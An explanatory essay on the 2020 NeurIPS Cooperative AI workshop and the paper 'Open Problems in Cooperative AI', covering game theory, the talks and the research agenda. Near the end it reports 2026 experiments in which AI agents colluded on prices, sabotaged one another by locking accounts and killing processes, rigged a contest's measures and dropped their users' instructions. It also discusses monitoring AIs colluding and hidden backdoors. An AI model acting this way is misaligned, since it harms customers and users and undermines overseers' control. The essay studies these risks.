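# The First Cooperative AI Workshop (NeurIPS 2020) and the Paper "Open Problems in Cooperative AI"

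## The workshop of 12 December 2020: origins, organisers and talks

The first Cooperative AI workshop took place online on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its organisers wanted AI researchers to study cooperation in its own right. This meant studying how to build machines that work well with people and other machines, and how AI might help people who would all gain by acting together but fail to do so. Eight researchers wrote a long paper for the workshop, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which set out the full agenda. A new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, followed in May 2021 with $15 million to fund work on cooperative AI.

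NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) is one of the largest yearly conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data or experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In 2020 it ran from 6 to 12 December, according to AIhub's *What's happening at #NeurIPS this week?* (2020), with the workshops, its informal part, at the end of the week. In its call for proposals, NeurIPS (2020) asked for medium-sized meetings on work in progress and future directions, each including "some form of community building". The Cooperative AI organisers also promised authors that they could still submit accepted papers to a journal or another conference, which made the workshop a low-risk place to try out the name of a new field.

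### The basic ideas

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "cooperation problem" for a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, firm, state or program. Cooperative AI is AI research that tries to help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The organisers' examples ranged from highway driving and shared language to disarmament and climate change. Cooperation can fail even when nobody is malicious or stupid, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why.

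Game theorists call any such situation a game and sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, whatever benefits one player benefits the others too, as when two cooks share a score in the video game Overcooked. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Mixed-motive games fall between the two, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but prefer different prices.

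An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The Stag Hunt shows how a group can get stuck in a bad one. In the version given in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict involving advanced AI, two players each choose to cooperate (hunt the stag) or defect (go after hares). They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 3 to 2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

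If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both players end up with 1 when they could have had 3, and they can't avoid this by aiming for a different equilibrium because none exists.

A change of rules would help. Suppose someone outside the game fines each defector 2 points. A player who defects against a cooperator now gets 2 instead of 4, and mutual defection gives each player −1, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Mechanism design is the work of finding rules like this, under which self-interested players reach a good collective result. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* notes that auctions, elections, tax codes and pay scales are all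 mechanisms in this sense.

The last idea comes from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. By 2020 the method had produced famous results in games, but mostly in games poorly suited to studying cooperation. The slides for a University of Waterloo course (2025) taught by Kate Larson, one of the workshop's organisers, list AI's successes in backgammon, checkers, chess, go, poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy, and describe these as by and large games of conflict. Two-player zero-sum games suited early research because they are mathematically convenient, but an agent that trains only on them never meets a situation in which cooperating would benefit it.

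### How the workshop came about

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge several earlier arguments that AI researchers should study more than cases of pure common interest. The oldest is from Sarit Kraus, who in 1997 called for research on mixed-motive cooperation and classified the field by the degree of common interest, the opportunity for building institutions, the number and kinds of agents, and the costs and capabilities of communication and computation. The 2020 paper uses much of the same scheme. Kraus also co-organised the workshop and gave one of its talks.

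Two other statements appeared in 2020. One was a white paper on AI and cooperation from the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that drafts research agendas for computer science. It was written for similar reasons but dealt mostly with cooperation between humans and machines. The other was a research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, from the AI safety community, part of which concerns cooperation. Three groups were writing down related ideas at about the same time, so it is hard to credit the workshop with originating the idea. Its contribution was to name the idea and present it to a machine-learning audience.

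Dafoe and colleagues date their first draft of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" to August 2019, ten months before they sent a statement of the workshop's aims to possible co-organisers on 4 June 2020. NeurIPS opened applications for workshops the next day and set 14 August as the date for its decisions. The statement went up on the workshop's website on 1 September.

The first call for papers, on the submissions site EasyChair (*CoopAI2020*, 2020), set a submission deadline of 18 September and a decision deadline of 1 October. The organisers then moved these to 2 October and 30 October. NeurIPS had suggested 2 October to all workshops and required decisions by 31 October, so the change probably just aligned this workshop with the others. The conference had planned to meet in Vancouver, but the whole workshop took place online. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" appeared on arXiv, an open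 archive of research papers, on 15 December, three days after the workshop.

### Organisers, sponsors and format

The conference's own record, NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020), lists nine organisers. Thore Graepel, Yoram Bachrach and Larson worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Larson was also at the University of Waterloo. Allan Dafoe led research on AI governance at Oxford. Gillian Hadfield was at the University of Toronto, Kraus at Bar-Ilan University in Israel and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. The programme of a later seminar series, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, lists Vincent Conitzer under Duke University and Oxford. The ninth organiser was Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Some of the nine later became trustees of the foundation.

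Four of the organisers (Dafoe, Graepel, Bachrach and Larson) also co-wrote the paper. Its second author, Edward Hughes of DeepMind, was one of the 49 people who reviewed submissions to the workshop, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops*, but was not an organiser.

DeepMind was a sponsor too, along with the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British non-profit with roots in machine-learning research, and the Partnership on AI, which brings companies, universities and civil-society groups together on AI policy. Sponsorship money helped participants from underrepresented groups pay their registration fees. Three of the nine organisers, one of the five invited speakers and seven of the paper's eight authors worked at DeepMind. That was a fairly narrow base for a project that hoped to draw in political science, economics and law, but the choice of speakers widened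 it somewhat by including James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, and Hadfield, a legal scholar.

The programme ran from 8.20 in the morning to 3.55 in the afternoon, US Eastern time. Graepel and Dafoe opened with a half-hour talk on the paper's themes, and five half-hour invited talks followed. All of these were recorded, and participants could watch them beforehand. The live part began at 11.30 with six fifteen-minute question sessions. Natasha Jaques of Google moderated them, and the audience sent in questions through the web service Sli.do. An hour-long poster session followed in GatherTown, a virtual space where visitors move an avatar between posters and talk to people nearby. The organisers had accepted 26 papers, and the four that won awards also had fifteen-minute talks in the afternoon.

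### Stone and Kraus: agents that fit in with others

This account is based on the abstracts that the speakers supplied to NeurIPS for four of the five talks. Those abstracts are the only written record, though video of the talks also exists.

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, 2020) addressed a problem that Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on for at least a decade. People on a team usually practise together, and engineers usually give a team of robots a common language and protocol in advance. Stone expects that robots and programs will increasingly have to cooperate with teammates they have never met, when no such preparation is possible. An agent must therefore be ready to work with many types of partner.

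In slides for an earlier talk under the same title, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone (2010) describes teammates whom other people programmed, who may be unable to communicate, who may have different abilities, and who will probably play imperfectly with no way to correct them. The task is to build one good team player rather than a good team. Stone ultimately treats this as a question for experiment. Given two candidate agents of similar individual skill, a set of possible teammates and a range of tasks, the experimenter draws a task at random and compares how the candidates do. Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein, who sat on the 2020 panel, both collaborated on that work.

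All of this belongs near the common-interest end of the range. In Stone's problem, the agent doesn't know how its teammates behave, but they are not rivals, so trust is hardly an issue. In a more recent talk, *Multiagent Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Era of Generative AI*, Stone reports extending the work to several controlled agents at once and to people who give the agents advice in ordinary language.

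Kraus spoke about a more practical setting, in which human operators handle a stream of tasks for human users. The tasks differ in urgency, difficulty and the knowledge they require. The examples in the NeurIPS abstract are specialists who remotely supervise treatment in patients' homes, operators who take over a self-driving vehicle when it needs a human, and bankers who serve customers online. A machine-learning agent follows the operator's work and recommends what to do next, and it can also learn from the operator.

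The aim is to need fewer operators while making users and the remaining operators more satisfied, and Kraus says that the agents may "eventually replace the operators in many of their tasks". The example therefore involves more conflict than the word "collaboration" suggests. An operator who teaches the agent well may be helping to eliminate their own job, which is a mixed-motive game of the kind Kraus had asked the field to study in 1997. Kraus does not discuss this conflict in the abstract.

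### Hadfield and Fearon: rules before skills

In their statement, the organisers proposed to arrange research around the capabilities of understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and devising bargains and institutions. Most of these are skills that a single agent can have to varying degrees. Hadfield and Fearon both argued, on different grounds, that such skills are not enough.

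Hadfield claimed that large-scale human cooperation depends on rules that third parties enforce, and that preferences, incentives to coordinate, and promises or favours between two parties cannot explain it. According to the abstract, "Cooperation is a group phenomenon and requires group infrastructure to maintain". In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine for defecting, the fine makes cooperation the better choice only if a third party collects it. If only the injured party can retaliate, a cheat can escape punishment by finding a new victim each time, but this does not work if bystanders punish cheats too.

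Hadfield concluded that machine learning researchers should build such norms and their enforcement into the environments where AI agents train, so that the agents learn to take part in collectively punishing those who break the community's rules. Hadfield regards this punishment as the cooperative activity that underlies all others.

The organisers also had institutions on their list, and Dafoe and colleagues grant that punishment is often critical to sustaining cooperation. Hadfield disagrees with them over what comes first. In a later seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation, she put this more sharply, asking researchers to reverse the usual picture, in which the individual is the foundation and cooperation is built on top. Her still later talk, *Alignment is social*, extends the argument to the problem of making AI systems behave as people want. It argues that a fixed document of principles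 is not enough, because the norms of human groups change and an AI system has to follow them as they do.

The argument seems strong for people but less certain for machines. Hadfield's evidence comes from people, and in the 2020 abstract the lesson is only "likely" to extend to cooperation among AI agents. Programs may be able to bind themselves in ways people can't. The workshop's statement mentions trusted hardware and cryptography, and if two programs can prove to each other what they will do, they have less need for a group to punish them. They would still need a norm for what counts as a breach.

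Fearon distinguished two problems. In the first, the players' preferences and the rules are given, and the task is to reach a good outcome. Economists call this equilibrium selection, and the Stag Hunt is a pure case. The second is to change the rules or the preferences so that people's choices lead to a better outcome. This is mechanism design, with a "social planner" as the designer. Fearon noted that political philosophers have long made the same distinction, for instance in arguments about the state of nature. It seemed fairly clear to Fearon how AI could help with the first problem, but less clear how it could help with the second, and Fearon ended the abstract by asking whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design".

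The distinction matters because skill at solving the first problem can be useless when the second is the obstacle. For example, two players in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma who perceive and communicate perfectly will still both defect if they cannot make binding commitments. Dafoe and colleagues allow for this by contrasting an individual's perspective with a planner's, though most of the capabilities they discuss are those of individuals.

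Later work partly answers Fearon's question. In a talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Raphael Köster of Google DeepMind described using reinforcement learning to find rules for sharing a common resource that users can exhaust. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then let a reinforcement learning agent test allocation rules on the imitations. The agent found rules that dealt with free-riders and led to larger surpluses and more equal shares. It did design a mechanism, but on a small scale, for one game, and the researchers had chosen the measure of success. People who write a constitution also have to decide what counts as success, and they disagree about it.

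### Isaac, the panel and the close

William Isaac, of DeepMind's Ethics and Society team, gave a talk titled *Can Cooperation make AI (and Society) Fairer?* (Isaac, 2020). He had earlier studied bias in machine-learning systems used in American criminal justice. NeurIPS printed no abstract for the talk, so the question in its title is the only written record of its content. The definition of Cooperative AI invites that question. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain equally from cooperating, but a bargain can raise joint welfare and still give one side nearly all of the gain.

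Larson chaired the 45-minute afternoon panel, which was meant to discuss the field's main open questions. Jaques, who researches reinforcement learning among several agents and people, joined Rosenschein, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Michael Wooldridge, of Oxford. The two professors came from the older field of multi-agent systems. Rosenschein's group had applied game theory and mechanism design to negotiation between programs long before deep learning became dominant in AI. After the prize-winners' talks, Horvitz closed the day with ten minutes of live remarks.

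## What "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argues

Dafoe and colleagues argue for a new field even though researchers in game theory, multi-agent systems and human–computer interaction had studied parts of cooperation for decades. They bet that these researchers would achieve more if they shared a vocabulary, worked on a common problem and talked to the biologists, economists and political scientists who also study cooperation. They also think an early start matters, because conventions are hard to change once everyone follows them. If companies deploy large numbers of AI systems that interact badly, the problems may be hard to fix later.

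### Most games allow some cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues support the bet with a chart of the 144 two-player games in which each player has two options and ranks the four possible outcomes. (Each player can rank them in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations, but this counts each game four times because relabeling either player's options doesn't change the game.) A game is pure conflict only if one player's ranking is the reverse of the other's, which is true of 6 of the 144. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by siding against the third.

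Counting possible games doesn't show how often each one occurs in life. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in life too, but they offer no count of real cases. This is plausible because even enemies at war usually share an interest in limiting the damage.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" compares how often different fields cite work on multi-agent problems of common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict. It sorts papers on these problems into the three categories using keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional". Work on pure conflict received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

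The keywords are only a rough proxy, as the authors acknowledge, and the errors may not be random. Machine-learning researchers often use chess and go to test general methods, so a keyword search may classify their work as being about conflict even when they weren't studying conflict. Even at face value, at least 85% of the citations went to something else. The study therefore supports a claim of relative neglect, but the neglect may have done less harm than it seems, because some methods carry over. Dafoe and colleagues mention a technique from poker programs that later improved results in mixed-motive games.

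### Understanding and communication

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" organises its agenda around four capabilities. The first is understanding, which an agent has when it adequately accounts for the consequences of its actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. In one example from Dafoe and colleagues, a researcher is happy to work on either of two problems as long as a colleague joins in, but the colleague strongly prefers one of them. If the first researcher doesn't know this and picks the other problem, both are worse off.

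Learning preferences from behaviour is an open problem, and more data may not solve it. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk gave an example that Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised in the *Alignment Newsletter*. One player proposes a split of $10, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player always refuses offers under $4. This player may be building a reputation for toughness, or may have made a commitment to refuse unfair splits. Both explanations fit any number of observed rounds, but in a final, one-off game, the reputation-builder would accept $1 and the committed player would refuse it.

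Better understanding can also make cooperation harder. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds, players who can reason all the way back from the last round will defect in the first, while those who can't reason that far may keep cooperating.

Communication is the second capability. Kate Larson's slides for the University of Waterloo course define it as the ability to share relevant information "explicitly and credibly", and credibility is usually harder to achieve. Two games from the 2020 paper show when talk can help. The table gives one player's payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, "cooperate" means hunting the stag.

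| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |

In the Stag Hunt, let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. Hunting the stag earns *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) on average, or 2.2*p* − 1.2, while hunting hares always earns 0. The stag is worth hunting only if *p* is above 1.2/2.2, about 55%. A player who thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner will hunt the stag should therefore hunt hares, even though both players would earn more by hunting the stag together. Saying "Stag" can fix this. If the partner believes the message, the partner's best reply is to hunt the stag, and the speaker should then hunt it too.

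Whether the partner should believe the message "Stag" depends on the payoffs for hunting hares. Here a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the partner does, so they gain nothing by lying. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's version of the game, a hare hunter gets 2 if the partner hunts the stag and 1 otherwise. A player who planned to hunt hares would also have a reason to say "Stag", so the partner would learn very little from hearing it.

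Shared meaning is another open problem. Researchers can train agents to invent their own signals and use them to solve tasks together, but the resulting languages typically lack basic features of human ones, such as building complex meanings out of simpler parts. Dafoe and colleagues think the method may work well for communication between machines, but that much work remains before people can communicate with machines this way.

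### Commitment and institutions

Talk can't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gives the higher payoff. Even a binding promise to cooperate fails if it is unconditional, because the partner can then get 1.5 instead of 1 by defecting. But if one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other player gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so cooperating is the better choice.

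Such a promise is hard to make binding. A commitment device can attach a penalty to breaking the promise, or it can remove the option of breaking it, as when an invading army burns its boats so that it can't retreat. Dafoe and colleagues note that conditional promises are hard for one party to construct alone, and that most of those in use, such as legal contracts, need the consent of several parties. An exception is a compact among American states, each of which promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same. The open problems include designing languages in which agents can write conditional commitments and working out which commitments would leave everyone better off.

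Institutions, the last capability, range from the convention of driving on one side of the road to constitutions. They can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by making the players meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of 1/(1 − *d*), while defecting at once earns 1.5 and nothing afterwards, so neither player gains by defecting if *d* is at least one third.

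One proposal is to let people state what a voting rule or market should achieve and have a machine-learning system design it. Dafoe and colleagues worry that the best design might be one that nobody can understand. They ask how much people value democratic procedures for their results and how much for being simple and open to inspection. They take growing mistrust of elections in several countries as a sign that simplicity matters a lot. They also cite Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

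### The line between cooperation and alignment

AI alignment is the work of giving a machine the preferences its human principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this vertical coordination. Cooperative AI mainly concerns horizontal coordination, among several principals whose preferences all count. It takes those preferences as given, so alignment is largely outside its scope. If alignment succeeds completely, a person and their machine have a pure common interest, but two such pairs can still face each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

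In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Dafoe went further and argued that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a good outcome. Even if alignment were solved, he argued, rival powers could each build AI that faithfully serves them and use it in a war. He also argued that a well-coordinated world could do without full alignment by deploying partly aligned systems only where they were safe. The first claim seems right, but the second assumes that people can tell where the safe limits are, which is hard with a system that might hide its aims. Dafoe described it as a strong claim that helps to motivate the case.

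Cooperative AI and alignment also partly overlap. Preference learning, which the 2020 paper includes under "understanding", is also a central method of alignment. Assistance games, in which a machine works out a person's goals while helping them, fit in either field. Rohin Shah expects that an AI system that is better at cooperating with humans would be easier to align.

More seriously, success at one can undermine the other. Some alignment techniques use AI systems to watch one another, and these fail if the systems collude. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this is probably one of the biggest downsides of Cooperative AI for safety. Vertical control may therefore depend on certain machines being unable to coordinate horizontally, so pursuing either field without regard to the other is risky.

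### The downsides and the case that cooperation is good overall

The 2020 paper has a full section on potential downsides. By definition, cooperation benefits those who cooperate, but it may harm everyone else. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web help criminals cooperate, and firms that cooperate to fix prices harm their customers. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law suggesting that pricing algorithms could raise the risk of collusion even without explicit communication.

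Another danger is that the same skills can be used for coercion. An agent that understands others can find their weak points, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. The foundation later adopted a funding rule to deal with these dual-use capabilities. It may be impossible to separate the good uses from the bad, because cooperation often depends on coercion. A contract, for example, works because anyone who breaks it faces punishment, which is close to the point Hadfield emphasized at the workshop. Rivalry between groups may also be one of the best ways to teach cooperation within them.

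Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to improve welfare overall. They give two theoretical arguments and a historical one.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" first argues that cooperation helps the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect and will often be smaller. But an indirect effect can still be large. When competing sellers agree to raise a price above cost, customers lose everything the sellers gain, plus the value of the purchases they no longer make. The argument therefore relies heavily on improvements in the ability to cooperate being "broadly distributed". If customers also became better at organising, they might bargain the price back down, but this wouldn't help anyone who can't take part in the bargaining.

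The other theoretical argument is that gains in coercion cancel out while gains in cooperation add up. If two chess players both train, neither gets much of an advantage, but if two people both get better at finding deals, both profit. This argument requires the gains in coercion to be fairly even, and the authors say it works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive coercion, they rely on deterrence and point out that the world has seen no more destruction since nuclear weapons arrived than before.

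Dafoe's later remarks weaken that example. He said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear brinkmanship had arguably caused more expected harm to humanity than the world wars. Both statements could be true, since a terrible risk can turn out well. But a policy for powerful AI should surely consider the risk as well as the result, and the threats did not cancel out if the risk is included.

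The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have generally beaten smaller, more parasitic ones, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states. This is evidence about which structures win, but those structures may be bad for their members. Dafoe conceded that farming probably lowered the health and welfare of the median person for thousands of years. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the example of factory farms, where human cooperation has been very bad for animals that can't negotiate. Dafoe accepted the example and saw it as a possible warning for humans, who could be left behind if AI systems cooperate much better with each other than with people.

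All this makes the hypothesis depend heavily on who gets the new skills, but doesn't refute it. Dafoe still thought it "probably true" in 2025. Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring capabilities that help cooperation more than coercion, such as the ability to make agreements that need everyone's consent. That would deal with threats but not with the exclusion of outsiders, since the members of a price-fixing ring all consent to it.

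### Whether cooperation will come by default

Another objection is that nobody needs to fund this research because the market will supply cooperative AI anyway. When Wiblin raised it, Dafoe agreed that almost any AI development will produce some cooperative skill as a by-product, but said the bet is on having more of it sooner, before AI systems become very powerful. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) supports Wiblin's premise. It predicts that developers will move beyond clever prompts and train agents for teamwork, and gives examples of products in which several copies of a model share a task. But those copies all work for the same user. A company has a stronger reason to make them good teammates than to make them good at reaching fair deals with a rival's agents.

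Dafoe calls the extreme version of the objection the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". The hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which outperform people at most tasks, will cooperate so well that they solve the world's coordination problems. If it is true, people can concentrate on alignment and leave the rest to AGI. Dafoe said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman lean towards this view.

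Dafoe is doubtful, because humans share a biology, read each other's faces and want broadly similar things, while AI systems might have strange goals and find one another hard to read. An AI might be willing to stake everything on a coin toss, which most people would not do. Letting a rival inspect an AI's internal workings wouldn't necessarily help, since a designer can hide a backdoor, a trigger that completely changes the system's behaviour.

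There are serious arguments against Dafoe's worry. Wiblin pointed out that one can copy an AI system and test how it behaves, which is impossible with a person. Shulman has proposed that two AI systems could jointly build a third, check that it favours neither side, and let it make decisions for them. In a 2022 talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Vincent Conitzer argued that agents designed to be unlike humans could escape tragedies such as the Prisoner's Dilemma in new ways, although many of researchers' intuitions about game theory would then fail. The disagreement depends largely on verification, because Dafoe's worry mostly goes away if AI systems can prove to each other what they will do but remains if backdoors stay hard to detect.

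Some people don't want AI to be socially skilled at an early stage. Dafoe names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, as having held this view. An AI that is brilliant at materials science but socially naive could still bring economic and medical advances, and it would be easier to manage. Dafoe answers that fast technical progress would itself cause disruptions, and that societies would need better cooperation to cope with them.

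"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes its authors as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning, and they wanted training environments where cooperation is essential and measurable. When some of them made the case again in the journal *Nature* in 2021, Rohin Shah agreed with the goals but doubted that training groups of agents by reinforcement learning was clearly the best route. He suggested it might be better to start with a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, and adjust it using human judgements of what is cooperative. That looks like good foresight, since the agents that now raise these problems in practice are built on language models.

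Such models are usually pleasant to talk to, but Dafoe distinguishes niceness from cooperative skill. Someone who sends an AI to negotiate wants a faithful delegate, and one that gives everything away serves them badly. A skilled delegate can find a deal that benefits both sides while still representing its own.

### What groups of agents did in 2026

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments directly relevant to these warnings. The company put copies of its Claude models together in some situations where they shared goals and others where their goals conflicted.

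Teamwork brought some benefit when agents shared a goal. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's finds were outside the areas the separate agents were told to search, and within those areas both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The clearer advantage was variety, since the two methods had only 12 finds in common and the agents on the team learned to specialise.

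An experiment by Anthropic later supported the paper's warning about collusion. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and instructions to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, sellers in such a market undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. This counts as cooperation under the 2020 definition, with the customers excluded.

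Yet in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could talk, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their rewards. Players who know they will all choose alike have an unusually good reason to cooperate, because they can only end up with mutual cooperation or mutual defection. These agents were alike and defected anyway, which is evidence against the idea that cooperation comes automatically with capability.

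Anthropic also tested whether agents know whom to trust. An agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the weaker groups failed at sharing and weighing information rather than at reasoning.

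In the most striking experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and unaware of the others. Each model did 120 runs of up to four hours. With every model, the copies soon treated one another as saboteurs and began sabotaging each other, for instance by locking accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed the others' work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first locked the others out and later relented.

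The Mythos 5 result is some evidence that cooperation improves as models do. But all the agents in a run were copies of one model, and Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more. Copies of one model can probably predict each other more easily than rival companies' systems could, so the experiment doesn't test Dafoe's worry about AI systems that can't understand one another.

The truces also raised a problem. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent tried to choose measures that would look neutral but favour its own language. The instructions were incompatible, so some users had to be disappointed, and in many of the peaceful runs the agents asked a human to step in. In the runs settled by contest, the agents solved the horizontal problem by deciding for themselves which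 instructions to drop.

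## The four papers that won awards

The workshop used double-blind review, and four of the 26 accepted papers won Best Paper Awards. David Parkes and Natasha Jaques, each a co-author of a winning paper, were also among the 49 reviewers, a sign that the field was still fairly small. The foundation's current page for the event, Cooperative AI, lists only 24 of the papers, omitting David Lee's "Modeling collaborative work in human computation" and "Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing" by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer.

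"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" called for more research on mixed-motive games, but none of the winning papers studies one. In three of them, everyone works towards the same reward. In the paper on social learning, each agent has its own reward and hardly affects anyone else's.

### Guessing what a partner is doing

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that prepare meals together in a simulated kitchen based on Overcooked. The agents share a reward, but they can't talk and have never trained together, which is close to the problem Stone described in his talk. To make a salad, they must chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on a plate and deliver it. Two agents may go for the same tomato or block each other in a narrow passage. In some kitchens a counter divides the room, so they have to pass things across it to finish the dish.

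The paper's method is called Bayesian Delegation. Each agent considers every way of assigning the agents to sub-tasks. With two agents and two sub-tasks there are four: they can split the sub-tasks in two ways, or both work on either one. An agent starts by favouring assignments that would take little time, then updates its beliefs after every move:

P(assignment | moves) ∝ P(assignment) × P(moves | assignment)

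An assignment becomes more probable when a cook's moves match what a competent cook with that job would do. Suppose an agent initially assigns equal probability to its partner going for the tomato or the lettuce, and each step the partner takes is twice as likely if the target is the tomato. After three such steps, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the tomato, or about 89%. The agent then acts on the most probable assignment. If it has a sub-task to itself, it predicts its partner's path and plans around it. If they share a sub-task, it computes the plan a single planner would choose for both of them and carries out its own part.

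Wang and colleagues compared this with four simpler methods in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives the average number of time steps taken, so lower is better. In the last column, each agent works with partners that use the other methods.

| Method | Two alike | Three alike | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Starts with all assignments equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
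| Never updates its starting beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy: ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

Bayesian Delegation came first in every column, but its lead over some rivals was small. With two agents, most of its advantage came from good starting beliefs, since agents that never updated those beliefs needed only about two more steps. With three agents, updating saved about seven steps. In mixed pairs, Bayesian Delegation performed almost the same as the method that starts with all assignments equally likely. It did help weak partners. Two greedy agents took 71 steps together, while a greedy agent paired with one using Bayesian Delegation took 59.

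The mixed pairs matter because agents can do very well with copies of themselves and badly with anyone else. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote another study using Overcooked, explained why on the podcast TalkRL. In a competitive game, an agent training against a copy of itself learns to exploit any weakness, so the weakness tends to disappear. When both players get the same payoff, two copies can settle into habits that would baffle a human partner, and training doesn't push them to change because those habits already earn the maximum score.

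In a separate test, 45 people watched six kitchen scenes and judged what each cook was trying to do. Bayesian Delegation's estimates matched their judgements better than those of the simpler methods. But it only covers ways of dividing up a recipe that everyone is following, so it can't represent a case like Anthropic's 2026 experiment, in which copies of Claude with incompatible instructions took one another for saboteurs.

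### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) required the helper to work out the goal as well. The helper, Bob, watches once as a human-like program called Alice does a household chore in a simulated home. Bob then joins Alice in a different home and must help with the same chore as quickly as possible. A goal is a list of results, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Bob trained on 1,011 tasks and was tested on combinations of results that had not appeared in training.

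Bob was fairly good at inferring goals. On ordinary chores, 85% of the results he inferred were correct, and he found 96% of the correct ones. When he saw only the end of the demonstration, these figures fell to 79% and 75%. They fell further, to 68% and 64%, when Alice combined two chores, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. The model had learned the combinations in its training data too closely.

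The versions of Bob that used a planner sped Alice up, but one that learned everything by reinforcement learning did no better than a Bob that acted at random. The version that learned everything usually picked up the right object and then failed to put it in the right place.

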